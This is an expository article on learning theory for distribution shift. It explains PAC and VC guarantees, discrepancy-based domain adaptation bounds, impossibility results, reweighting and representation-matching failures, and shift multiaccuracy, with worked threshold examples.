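# Learnability of out-of-distribution generalisation: which distribution shifts a learner can be guaranteed to handle

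## What it means to learn when test data differ from training data

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a predictor to stay accurate on data from a different source than its training data. For example, a spam filter trained on some users' mail has to sort another user's mail, and a part-of-speech tagger trained on the few genres with labelled text has to handle other genres. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses both examples to motivate the formal question of which relationships between training data and test data are enough for a learner to succeed.

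A guarantee is a proof, available before anyone has seen the test labels, that a learning method will succeed on every case of a stated kind, whereas an experiment can show only that one predictor transferred to one test set. Learning theory has long had such proofs for data that do not shift. They are a good place to start because most of the difficulties discussed below come from a single step in them.

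### Learning from independent, identically distributed data

The standard model is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Each input x has a label y, either 0 or 1. A labelled distribution D assigns probabilities to pairs (x, y), which determines both how often each input occurs and how probable each label is given the input. The error of a predictor h, written err_D(h), is the probability that h(x) differs from y on a random pair from D. The learner receives m independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) training examples drawn from D and returns a predictor. The error of this predictor is compared with the errors of those in a hypothesis class H, a set of predictors fixed in advance.

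In the realisable case, some predictor in H makes no errors on D, and the learner must return a predictor with error at most ε. The agnostic case drops this assumption, and the learner must return a predictor whose error is within ε of the smallest error of any predictor in H. In both cases the learner may fail with probability at most δ, since a random sample is occasionally unrepresentative. The sample size m may depend on ε, δ and H, but not on D, which the learner does not know.

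For a finite H in the realisable case the proof is short. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, analyse a learner that returns any predictor in H that fits all m examples. Call a predictor bad if its error exceeds ε. One random example lands where a bad predictor errs with probability greater than ε, so the predictor survives that example with probability below 1 − ε. It survives m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are no more than |H| bad predictors, and the chance that at least one survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

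m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With 1,000 predictors, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 20 × (6.908 + 4.605) = 230.3, so 231 examples are enough to have 99 per cent confidence that the error is at most 5 per cent. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the size of H, so a million predictors would need 369 examples. But halving ε doubles the bound.

Some infinite classes are learnable, although the bound does not cover them. In one such class, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each predictor labels an input 0 up to some threshold and 1 above it. A threshold that fits the data has a large error only if it is too far from the true one, and one example close to the true threshold on each side rules that out. For the same ε and δ, 106 examples suffice.

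The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, determines whether a class is learnable. H shatters a set of points if its predictors can label those points in every possible way, and the VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because a threshold can give any one point either label, but no threshold labels the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Intervals have VC dimension 2, and axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. The number of parameters is an unreliable guide to the VC dimension, since one family of predictors built from a sine wave has a single parameter and infinite VC dimension.

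Suppose H shatters some set of 2m points. A sample of m examples from this set reveals the labels of at most half of the points, and every labelling of the rest agrees with some predictor in H. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that for any learner there is a realisable distribution on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A class of infinite VC dimension is therefore unlearnable. The converse also holds, so in binary classification finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for both realisable and agnostic learning. This condition depends only on H, so checking it requires no knowledge of the distribution D.

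### The step that fails under shift

Suppose the training examples come from a distribution Q and errors are measured under a different distribution P, and assume for now that the same rule labels both. A predictor h is bad if err_P(h) > ε. Let E be the set of inputs on which h errs. Each training example falls in E with probability Q(E), so h labels all m training examples correctly with probability (1 − Q(E))^m. If the training and test distributions are the same, Q(E) is the error of h and so exceeds ε. Under shift, the error is P(E), and a large P(E) places no lower bound on Q(E). If E has 10 per cent of the test probability and 0.1 per cent of the training probability, h labels 231 training examples correctly about 79 per cent of the time. If E has no training probability, h labels all the training examples correctly with probability 1, however many there are.

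The VC bound has the same weakness. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, observe that its proof uses only one fact about the training distribution, which is that a bad predictor errs on it with at least some minimum probability. If an assumption guarantees such a minimum, the theorem still holds but requires a larger sample. The minimum can be zero when test inputs include points that never occur in training.

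A learner can fail on shifted test data however many training examples it has, even when the problem is realisable and the VC dimension is 1. Let H consist of the 1,000 thresholds 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1.000, and let the true threshold be 0.7. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and test inputs between 0.5 and 1. All training inputs fall below 0.7, so every training label is 0, and all 501 thresholds from 0.5 upwards fit the data perfectly, whether there are 231 examples or 231 million. A learner that returns 0.5 errs on 40 per cent of test inputs, and one that returns 1.000 errs on 60 per cent.

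A smaller H does not help if labels may change as well. Let H contain only two predictors, "always 0" and "always 1". With i.i.d. data in the realisable case, a single example shows which is right. Now suppose every training label is 0, while the test labels are either all 0 or all 1. The learner receives the same training data in both cases, and the test errors of any predictor it returns add up to 1 across the two, so in one of them it errs at least half the time. Since no learner can handle every shift, each guarantee must first specify a shift class, which is the set of pairs of training and test distributions that the guarantee covers.

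### When a relation between the distributions suffices

Ben-David and colleagues turned this requirement into a definition. Their learner receives m labelled examples from Q and n unlabelled inputs from P. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ over both samples, the predictor A(L, U) that it returns satisfies

err_P(A(L, U)) ≤ min over h in H of err_P(h) + ε.

Here L is the labelled sample and U is the unlabelled sample. If H has no best predictor, the infimum replaces the minimum. A relation R among P, Q and H suffices if there is a single learner A such that, for every ε and δ, there are sample sizes m and n with which A succeeds on every triple (P, Q, H) that satisfies R. The sample sizes can depend on ε and δ, but not on the triple.

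The learner and its sample sizes must be fixed before the pair of distributions is chosen. Otherwise the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because for any single P there is a "learner" that ignores its data and returns a near-best predictor for P. PAC learning likewise requires that m not depend on D.

In the i.i.d. case, the relation is "P and Q are equal". The definition then reduces to agnostic PAC learning, and the relation suffices exactly when H has finite VC dimension. The opposite extreme is the relation that holds for every pair (P, Q), which does not suffice even when H contains only the two constant predictors.

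A learner that must run efficiently can sometimes do better when the training distribution differs from the test distribution. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that a class of Boolean functions can be learnable from some training distribution but not learnable when the training and test distributions are the same.

Ben-David and colleagues also set out three requirements for a useful assumption. An expert in the application should be able to judge whether it roughly holds, it should have a precise mathematical form, and it should be strong enough to yield a guarantee. Their impression in 2010 was that very few of the assumptions then in use met all three. The first and third are hard to satisfy together, because an assumption strong enough to prove a theorem often concerns the test labels, which nobody has.

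### Covariate, label and concept shift

Practitioners usually classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same, as when a hospital starts to see older patients with the same diseases. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change. In concept shift, the probability of a label given the input changes, as when a company revises its rule for what counts as spam.

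These names specify what changes but not by how much, so they are a poor substitute for a shift class. The threshold example with training inputs below 0.5 was a pure covariate shift, and every learner failed on it. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift is not enough to guarantee learning, even when combined with either one of two other common assumptions.

The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift is also not always well defined. Concept shift is a difference between training and test label probabilities at the same input, and an input that never occurs in training has no training label probability to compare. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, say this is why existing error bounds become loose and cannot be estimated from samples when the training and test inputs cover different regions.

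### What a definition has to settle

Researchers broadly agree on what learnability means for i.i.d. data, but not for shifted data. Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that learnability under shift has been very hard to define formally, and that even papers that assume the same available data give guarantees that cannot be ranked against one another. Any definition requires several choices, each of which can change whether a problem counts as learnable.

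Whether a learner can handle a shift depends partly on the data it sees. It may see only labelled training examples, or it may also see unlabelled test inputs or a few test labels. It may also see labelled samples from several domains, where a domain is a single data distribution, such as the patients of one hospital. Changing the available data can remove the difficulty entirely. In the example of the two constant predictors, a single labelled test example is enough.

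Defining learnability also requires choosing the shift class and the benchmark for the learner's error. The natural benchmark is the best test error in H, as in the definition above, but it is often unachievable, and many theorems use a looser one. Stavropoulos examines the usual agnostic form of testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), in which the learner may reject a whole test set instead of returning a predictor. If it accepts, its test error may be as large as opt + λ + ε. Here opt is the smallest training error in H, and λ, the joint error, is the smallest sum of training and test error that any single predictor in H achieves. When the two distributions coincide, λ equals 2·opt and the bound becomes 3·opt + ε. If the best predictor errs 5 per cent of the time, this definition therefore allows an error of about 15 per cent, whereas classical agnostic learning guarantees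 about 5 per cent.

That constant factor affects computation time. For linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, known algorithms reach 1.01·opt + ε in polynomial time. Reaching opt + ε takes time of order d raised to a multiple of 1/ε² in the statistical query model, which covers many common learning techniques. A definition with the looser benchmark can therefore make the problem far easier, and results proved under one definition do not carry over to the other.

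A guarantee may cover every test distribution in the shift class, or only most of the domains in some population. In the second case, the number of domains the learner must see depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. The learner may also be allowed to abstain on some inputs, which makes guarantees possible for far more test distributions but leaves those inputs without a prediction.

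Even with all this fixed, whether a class H is learnable can depend on the order in which things are chosen. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, study a learner that sees the correct label of every input in a finite training region and must recover the rule exactly on an infinite set of inputs. The region grows in steps along a sequence. If the number of steps may depend on both the rule and the sequence, every countable H is learnable. If the number may depend only on the sequence, H has to be finite to be learnable. If the number must be fixed before the sequence is chosen, no H with more than two rules is learnable.

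The last result follows from there being only two labels. Given any three predictors, at least two agree at each input, so some pair must agree on infinitely many inputs. A learner trained only on those inputs cannot tell that pair apart, however many it sees. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee of this kind depends on both the hypothesis class and the arrangement of domains. Their theorem concerns exact recovery, which is a severe demand, and does not settle whether approximate learning is possible. However, guarantees also depend on both the class and the domains in much milder settings.

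*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) shows that learnability depends on the permitted distributions in online learning, where the learner predicts one label at a time and then sees the answer. An adversary picks the distribution of each new input from a permitted set. If the set contains one distribution, finite VC dimension is enough for learning. If it contains all distributions, the Littlestone dimension determines whether H is learnable. This stricter measure is infinite even for thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1. Between these extremes, learnability depends on how much probability the permitted distributions can place on the regions where predictors in H disagree. The same class of thresholds can therefore be learnable under one permitted set and unlearnable under another.

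| Work | Data the learner sees | Benchmark | Where it must succeed | May it abstain or reject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | Labelled training examples, unlabelled test inputs | Best test error in H | Every pair that satisfies the relation | No |
| Stavropoulos, on standard TDS learning | Labelled training examples, unlabelled test inputs | opt + λ | Every test set it accepts | Yes, unless training and test inputs have the same distribution |
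| Yang and colleagues | All labels in a finite region | Exact recovery of the rule | All inputs, with several orders of choice | No |
| Blanchard and Kpotufe | Each label after the prediction | Best fixed predictor in H | Every permitted sequence of distributions | No |

### Weak and strong learning come apart

PAC theory distinguishes weak learning, in which the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing, from strong learning, in which it has to reach any accuracy asked of it. The two are equivalent for i.i.d. data because boosting turns a weak learner into a strong one. Boosting retrains the weak learner with more weight on the examples it got wrong, then combines the resulting predictors.

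Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* that the equivalence between weak and strong learning fails under shift. They allow the learner a fixed number of examples from the test distribution, possibly none, and unlimited data from outside it. Weak learning means that enough outside data lowers the learner's error, with probability as close to 1 as desired. Strong learning means that enough outside data brings the error within any ε of the optimum.

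Their counterexample again uses thresholds, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both training and test. The training threshold is 0.6, the test threshold is some unknown z between 0.7 and 1, and the learner has no test examples. This is a concept shift, since the labels between 0.6 and z change. Weak learning is possible because a learner that returns the training threshold errs on a fraction z − 0.6 of test inputs, between 10 and 40 per cent, which is better than the 50 per cent of a coin flip. Strong learning is still impossible, since the training data are the same whatever z is. For example, a predictor within 1 per cent of the correct one for z = 0.7 is wrong on at least 19 per cent of inputs when z = 0.9. Boosting cannot help, because it only corrects errors that show up in the training data.

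Geisa and colleagues distinguish weak learning from an even more modest goal, improvement on average. Suppose the test threshold is 0.8 and a coin flip decides whether the whole training set comes from threshold 0.7 or threshold 0.1. With plenty of data, the learner's error is close to 10 per cent in the first case and 70 per cent in the second. The average error of 40 per cent is better than guessing, but half the time the learner does worse than it would have with no training data.

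The separation of weak from strong is sound, but the weak notion is easy to satisfy for reasons that have little to do with transfer. In the counterexample, the training data carry no information about z. A learner that knew only the permitted range could return 0.85 without looking at any data and would never err on more than 15 per cent of inputs. It would improve on guessing because the baseline, a learner that flips coins, is poor. A learner can therefore be guaranteed to beat its own baseline even when the training examples carry no information about which test distribution it faces.

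## Test distributions that the hypothesis class can barely tell from training

The first general guarantee for shifted data applies when any two predictors in the hypothesis class H disagree about as often on test inputs as on training inputs, and some single predictor in H has low error on both distributions. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, turned these conditions into a bound on test error. Much of the later theory of domain adaptation, which is learning from labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, builds on this bound or tries to fix its weaknesses.

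### The bound and its proof

Write Q(h ≠ h′) for the probability that the predictors h and h′ disagree on a random training input, and P(h ≠ h′) for the same probability on a test input. The discrepancy is the largest gap between the two that any pair of predictors in H produces:

disc(Q, P) = max over h, h′ in H of |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|.

In the same notation, the joint error is

λ = min over h in H of [err_Q(h) + err_P(h)].

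Every predictor h in H then satisfies

err_P(h) ≤ err_Q(h) + disc(Q, P) + λ.

To prove the bound, let h* be the predictor that achieves λ. If h errs on a test input, either h* errs there too or the two predictors disagree, so err_P(h) ≤ err_P(h*) + P(h ≠ h*). The definition of discrepancy gives P(h ≠ h*) ≤ Q(h ≠ h*) + disc(Q, P). Since h and h* can disagree on a training input only if at least one of them is wrong, Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ err_Q(h) + err_Q(h*). Adding the three inequalities gives the bound, since the two errors of h* sum to λ.

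For example, let H be the thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1. Training inputs are spread evenly, while 60 per cent of test inputs fall in the lower half and 40 per cent in the upper half. Two thresholds disagree on the interval between them. No interval's probability changes by more than that of the lower half, which rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so the discrepancy is 0.10. The correct threshold is 0.5, but 1 per cent of labels in each distribution are wrong at random, so λ = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A predictor with a training error of 0.05 therefore has a test error of at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17.

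The actual test error is much lower, at 5.8 per cent if the learner's threshold is too low and 4.2 per cent if it is too high. The bound is loose because it allows for the pair of predictors most affected by the shift, whereas the learner's threshold and the correct one disagree only on a short interval.

When the discrepancy and λ are both small, ordinary training succeeds without any test inputs. The smallest training error in H is at most λ, so a learner that minimises training error on a large enough sample has a test error of at most 2λ + disc(Q, P) + ε.

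### Which terms the learner can estimate

The learner can estimate err_Q(h) from its labelled examples and, if H has finite VC dimension, the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs. This is an advantage over the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) explains that no finite sample is enough to estimate total variation for arbitrary distributions, and that total variation also counts differences that are irrelevant to H.

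Estimating the discrepancy amounts to training a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, using only the regions where two predictors in H disagree. With equal numbers of test and training inputs, the discrepancy is 1 minus twice the error of the best such classifier. In the threshold example, the best classifier labels inputs in the lower half "test" and those in the upper half "training". It is wrong 45 per cent of the time, so the discrepancy is 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10.

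A precise estimate can require a lot of data. The theorem in the survey adds a sampling term of 4√((2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ))/m′), where d is the VC dimension of H and m′ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution. For thresholds, with δ = 0.05 and 10,000 inputs from each distribution, this term is 0.19, which is more than the other three terms of the example combined. With a million inputs from each, it falls to 0.02.

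An early application to real data shows that the distance between inputs can track test error only loosely. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues adapted a part-of-speech tagger from financial news to biomedical abstracts and measured a closely related distance that runs from 0 to 2. Computing this distance exactly requires the best linear separator, which is computationally intractable to find in general. They trained an approximate one instead, so their figures are not valid upper bounds.

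| Input representation | Training loss | Estimated distance (0 to 2) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features, about 3 million | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 dimensions | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random projection made the two kinds of text hard to tell apart, but it discarded information about the tags and had the highest test error. Structural correspondence learning, which relates features through those that are frequent in both domains, kept both the distance between the domains and the training loss low. However, the original features did nearly as well, even though their distance was close to the maximum.

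The learner generally cannot estimate λ without test labels. With i.i.d. data, it can tell from high training error that the class contains no good predictor. Under shift, some predictor in H may match the correct rule on the training inputs even though none comes close to it on the test inputs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but argued that it does not occur in realistic problems when H is rich enough, because the correct rule is about equally simple in both domains. This is plausible for part-of-speech tagging, but the learner cannot confirm it from unlabelled data.

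Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues also analysed a learner that minimises a weighted average of its errors on training examples and on labelled test examples. According to their bound, the learner should ignore the training data once it has about d/A² labelled test examples, where A is the sum of the discrepancy, its sampling term and λ. With d = 10 and A = 0.12, that is about 700 examples.

### Two labellings that the data cannot distinguish

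The bound applies even to a learner that ignores the test inputs. In their paper on impossibility theorems, Ben-David and colleagues proved that a learner that uses those inputs still needs both conditions, even under covariate shift.

They begin with an example in which the discrepancy is tiny but ordinary training fails. It uses 2,000 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, numbered from 0. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the test inputs are the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. H consists of thresholds that label inputs 1 below the threshold and 0 from the threshold upwards. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both distributions, so no input's label probability changes. The discrepancy is only 0.001 because odd and even points alternate, so any interval contains nearly equal numbers of each.

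A threshold that fits the training data must lie at or below the first odd point. It then gives label 0 to at least 999 of the 1,000 test points, all of which have label 1. The bound permits this failure because λ is 0.999. Raising the threshold to get one more test point right makes one more training point wrong, so no predictor in H does well on both.

A richer class would not help. Adding the predictor that labels odd points 0 and even points 1 to H would make λ 0, but it would also raise the discrepancy to 1, because this predictor and "always 0" agree on every training point and disagree on every test point. In general, enlarging H can never increase λ or decrease the discrepancy.

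The impossibility theorem extends this failure to every learner. With the inputs and training labels unchanged, suppose the test points are labelled either by g, which gives them all label 1, or by g′, which gives them all label 0. Covariate shift holds under both. The learner sees labelled odd points and unlabelled even points, with the same distribution under g and g′. As with the two constant predictors in the previous section, the test errors under g and g′ of any predictor it returns sum to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

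This is true for every sample the learner might receive, so for at least one of the labellings the learner's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, however large the samples are. Yet H contains a perfect predictor for either labelling ("always 1" or "always 0"). Covariate shift and a small discrepancy are therefore not enough to guarantee learning. The theorem covers every class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs. Assuming a small λ would rule out g and so remove the difficulty in this example.

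The proof for the other condition uses the same argument with a small λ and a large discrepancy. The training inputs are spread over the interval from 0 to 1 and have label 1, except between 0.97 and 0.99, where the label is 0. Training inputs above 0.99 are all odd points, and every test input is an even point above 0.99. As before, g labels every test point 1 and g′ labels every test point 0.

Under g, "always 1" is right on every test input and wrong on 2 per cent of training inputs. Under g′, the threshold at 0.97 is right on every test input and wrong on 1 per cent of training inputs. So in both cases λ is at most 0.02, and covariate shift holds. But the learner cannot tell g from g′ from its data, so its test errors under g and g′ again sum to 1. The discrepancy is 0.99, because the last stretch contains 1 per cent of training inputs and all test inputs. This theorem applies to thresholds,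 linear classifiers and many other classes.

Covariate shift therefore cannot replace either condition. It is also redundant when both conditions hold, because the proof of the bound never uses it.

One objection is that these constructions rely on training and test inputs that never coincide. Ben-David and colleagues reply that the outcome would be the same if every point had a very small probability under both distributions. If there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, and the covariate shift assumption then places no constraint on the labels that the learner sees. The reply is convincing for very small probabilities, but what can be proved changes under a weight ratio assumption, which says that training covers every test region with some minimum probability.

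Small discrepancy and small λ are necessary only when the learner knows nothing else about how the training and test distributions are related. For example, suppose the inputs do not shift but every test label is the opposite of the training label. Then λ is 1, but a learner that knows the labels are reversed can train as usual and invert its predictions.

### Reweighting can rescue one task and ruin another

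When test inputs look different from training inputs, a learner can give more weight to the training examples that resemble test inputs, choosing the weights to minimise the discrepancy, and then train on the weighted sample. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks with identical training data and identical test inputs, and this method helps on one and hurts on the other.

In both tasks, training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and test inputs are spread evenly from 0.9 to 1. Training inputs between 0.7 and 0.9 have label 0, and the rest have label 1. H is again the class of thresholds that label inputs 1 below the threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training returns the threshold 0.7, which has a training error of 0.1 and labels every test input 0. Reweighting moves the weight to the training examples above 0.9, which all have label 1, so the learner labels every test input 1.

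| | Test labels all 1 | Test labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of ordinary training | 1 | 0 |
| Test error after reweighting | 0 | 1 |
| λ before reweighting | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Discrepancy before reweighting | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Covariate shift holds | Yes | No |

These values are the limits for large samples. The learner cannot tell from its data which task it faces, and neither the discrepancy nor λ shows which method will work.

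The pair is limited evidence against reweighting, because it does not show that reweighting fails when covariate shift holds and training covers the test inputs. Reweighting is a method for covariate shift, and the task on which it fails violates covariate shift. Inputs above 0.9 have label 1 in training and label 0 in the test. Using odd points for training and even points for testing above 0.9 restores covariate shift, as in the proof of the theorem, and reweighting still fails. But then the training examples that receive the weight lie near the test inputs without coinciding with them.

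The failure appears in the bound as an increase in λ. When the test labels are all 0, reweighting reduces the discrepancy from 0.9 to nearly 0 but raises λ from 0.1 to 1, because the weighted training labels are the opposite of the test labels. Stavropoulos makes the general point that minimising training error plus discrepancy over reweighted samples can increase λ by an arbitrary amount, and that the learner cannot observe the increase.

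### Matching representations across domains

A neural network can also be trained to reduce the discrepancy. The network first maps each input to a representation, a list of computed features, and then predicts the label from those features. In domain-adversarial training, a second network is trained to distinguish training representations from test representations, while the first is trained to prevent this and to classify the training examples correctly. The learner thus minimises the two terms of the bound that it can estimate, the training error and the discrepancy.

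*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) showed with a simple example that this can fail completely. Training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and have label 1 above −1/2. Test inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. The predictor that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is right on every input, so λ is 0 if H is the class of intervals.

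A representation that adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every test input spreads both sets evenly from 0 to 1, so they match perfectly. But the training label is 1 when the representation is above 1/2, while the test label is 1 when it is below 1/2. At each point, every predictor that uses this representation is wrong on exactly one of the two distributions, so its training and test errors sum to 1, and a learner that fits the training data perfectly gets every test label wrong.

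The change of representation reduces the discrepancy from 1 to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1. Their sum is still 1, but all of it now comes from λ, which the learner cannot estimate. Mapping each test input x to 2 − x instead would have worked, because the representations would still match and the test label would be 1 above 1/2, as in training. Both representations allow zero training error and zero discrepancy, so the learner cannot tell from its data which one works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that matching inputs cannot create labels where the training data contain no information about them.

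Matching can also fail because the proportions of the labels differ between training and test. Suppose half of the training labels and 90 per cent of the test labels are 1. If the representations match perfectly, any predictor outputs 1 equally often on both distributions. On each distribution, its error is at least the difference between how often it outputs 1 and how often the label is 1, so its training and test errors sum to at least 0.4. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that also covers imperfect matching, but it is only about 0.07 in this case. They acknowledge that it is not always the tightest possible.

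They also ran domain-adversarial training on three sets of digit images with different label proportions. In all four transfers they tried, test accuracy rose quickly for the first ten or so iterations, then declined gradually while training accuracy kept improving. The decline is consistent with their theorem, although other differences between the image sets could also have contributed. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) extends the impossibility result to several other methods for learning matched representations.

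Zhao and colleagues also proposed a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the training and test labelling rules. This difference is zero under covariate shift, so the bound would imply that covariate shift and a small discrepancy are enough for learning. The odd and even points are a counterexample. The proof requires the labelling rules to belong to H, a condition missing from the theorem. The example does not meet this condition, because no threshold function assigns 0 to odd points and 1 to even points.

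### When the bound is vacuous

A bound on an error rate is vacuous if it is 1 or more. Aaronson and colleagues object that this happens even when generalisation ought to be easy. Suppose a feature unrelated to the label, such as the colour of one pixel, has one value throughout training and another throughout the test. If H contains two predictors that differ only in how they respond to that feature, they agree on every training input but disagree on every test input. The discrepancy is then 1, even if the learner's own predictor ignores the feature and makes no errors.

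The objection is correct and applies beyond contrived cases. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) evaluated existing bounds on image classification tasks and found them all vacuous. Much of the looseness came from the sampling terms, particularly where they interact with the measure of shift. Combining the bounds with a newer, data-dependent analysis made them much tighter. More data or better statistics can reduce this looseness, but they do not help with the changed pixel, because the discrepancy itself is 1 there.

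Part of the looseness comes from taking the maximum over all pairs of predictors, when only one predictor is going to be used. For a fixed predictor h, define

disc_h = max over f in H of [P(h ≠ f) − Q(h ≠ f)].

This is never larger than disc(Q, P) when h belongs to H, and it can replace disc(Q, P) in the bound without any other change to the proof.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use this quantity to remove λ as well. The error of h is the rate at which it disagrees with the correct labels. They assume that this rate rises from training to test by no more than h's rate of disagreement with the worst "critic", a simple predictor chosen to agree with h on training inputs and disagree with it on test inputs. Under that assumption, the test error of h is at most err_Q(h) + disc_h, apart from sampling error.

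The paper's argument for the assumption is that if every simple rule consistent with the training data implies low test error, then the test error is more likely to be low than the correct rule is to be very complicated. This is reasonable if simple rules on top of existing representations already do well under shift. The assumption fails for the odd and even points, where no threshold gives disc_h above 0.001 for the predictor "always 0", while the correct labels give 1. If the class of critics includes rules that depend on an irrelevant pixel, the paper's bound is vacuous too.

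The bound also depends on finding the worst critic, which in practice the learner searches for by optimising a smooth substitute for disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that if the search misses the worst critic, it underestimates disc_h. The resulting bound is too low, and the true error may exceed it.

### Shift multiaccuracy

A learner that minimises training error has a test error of at most opt + disc_h + λ + ε, where opt is again the smallest training error in H and ε is the sampling error. The impossibility theorems show that no learner can remove λ from this bound in the worst case, but they don't show whether a learner can remove opt. Stavropoulos proved that a learner can do so by minimising something other than its training error.

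The shift multiaccuracy error of a predictor h is

SMAE(h) = max over f in H of [P(h ≠ f) − err_Q(f)].

It is small if h disagrees with each f in H on test inputs no more often than f errs on training examples. So h must agree on most test inputs with any f that has low training error, but may often disagree with an f that has high training error. The learner can estimate P(h ≠ f) from unlabelled test inputs and err_Q(f) from labelled training examples, so the definition involves no test labels.

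Two inequalities connect this quantity to the earlier bound. The first is

err_P(h) ≤ SMAE(h) + λ.

The proof uses the predictor h* that achieves λ. The test error of h is at most err_P(h*) + P(h ≠ h*), and by definition P(h ≠ h*) is at most err_Q(h*) + SMAE(h). The two errors of h* again sum to λ. Unlike the classical proof, this one does not use the training error of h, so the bound has no term for it.

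The other inequality shows how to make SMAE(h) small. Let MAE(h), the ordinary multiaccuracy error, be the same expression with Q(h ≠ f) in place of P(h ≠ f). Then

SMAE(h) ≤ MAE(h) + disc_h.

For any f in H, moving from test to training inputs changes the disagreement between h and f by at most disc_h, and the disagreement on training inputs is at most err_Q(f) + MAE(h). Together, the two inequalities give

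err_P(h) ≤ MAE(h) + disc_h + λ.

No predictor in H can have training error below opt, but a known algorithm can bring MAE(h) close to 0 by repeatedly calling an agnostic learner for H. The predictor the algorithm returns may be randomised, meaning that it sometimes picks a label at random.

A small example shows how randomisation helps. Suppose training and test inputs have the same distribution, and H contains two predictors, f₁ and f₂, which disagree on 20 per cent of inputs and are both right on the rest. Where they disagree, half of the training labels match f₁ and half match f₂, so each predictor has a training error of 0.1. The test labels for those inputs either all match f₁ or all match f₂, so λ is 0.1.

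A learner that returns f₁ has a test error of 0.2 if the test labels match f₂. This equals opt + λ, so the classical bound is exact for that learner. A predictor that chooses a label at random in the disputed region has a test error of 0.1 whether the test labels match f₁ or f₂. It disagrees with each of f₁ and f₂ on 10 per cent of inputs, which is also their training error. Its shift multiaccuracy error is therefore 0, and the new bound is exact as well.

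Removing opt can at most halve opt + λ, because opt never exceeds λ. In the threshold example at the start of this section, where the best training error is 0.01, a learner that minimises training error has a guarantee of 0.01 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.13, ignoring sampling error, and removing opt lowers this only to 0.12. The new bound still contains λ, and disc_h can be hard to compute even for simple classes. Stavropoulos also uses shift multiaccuracy to redefine TDS learning, which yields new results on its computational complexity.

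A predictor with a better guarantee can also have a higher error. Suppose the training and test distributions are the same, H contains only the two constant predictors, and each label is 1 with probability 0.9. The predictor that always outputs 1 is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A predictor that outputs 1 at random with probability 0.9 has a shift multiaccuracy error of 0 but is wrong 18 per cent of the time.

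## Test distributions that reweight what training covered

Many shifts change how often inputs occur without adding new kinds of input. A hospital that opens a clinic for older people will see more of them, but its existing records already include some. If every event that is likely at test time also had some minimum probability in training, and the correct label of each input stays the same, the i.i.d. proof still works with a larger sample. The proof fails again when H contains a good predictor for the test data but none for the training data.

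### The weight ratio

Let Q and P be the training and test distributions, as before. For an error level ε, the weight ratio r(ε) is the smallest value of Q(E)/P(E) over all events E with P(E) ≥ ε. It is at most 1, because the event containing every input has probability 1 under both distributions. A weight ratio of 0.1 means that any event with test probability of at least ε was at least a tenth as likely in training.

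Suppose that one rule labels both training and test inputs, and that H contains it. A predictor with test error above ε errs on an event E with P(E) > ε, so its training error Q(E) is greater than ε·r(ε). The i.i.d. proof then goes through with ε·r(ε) in place of ε. For a finite class, it is therefore enough to have

m ≥ (1/(ε·r(ε)))(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

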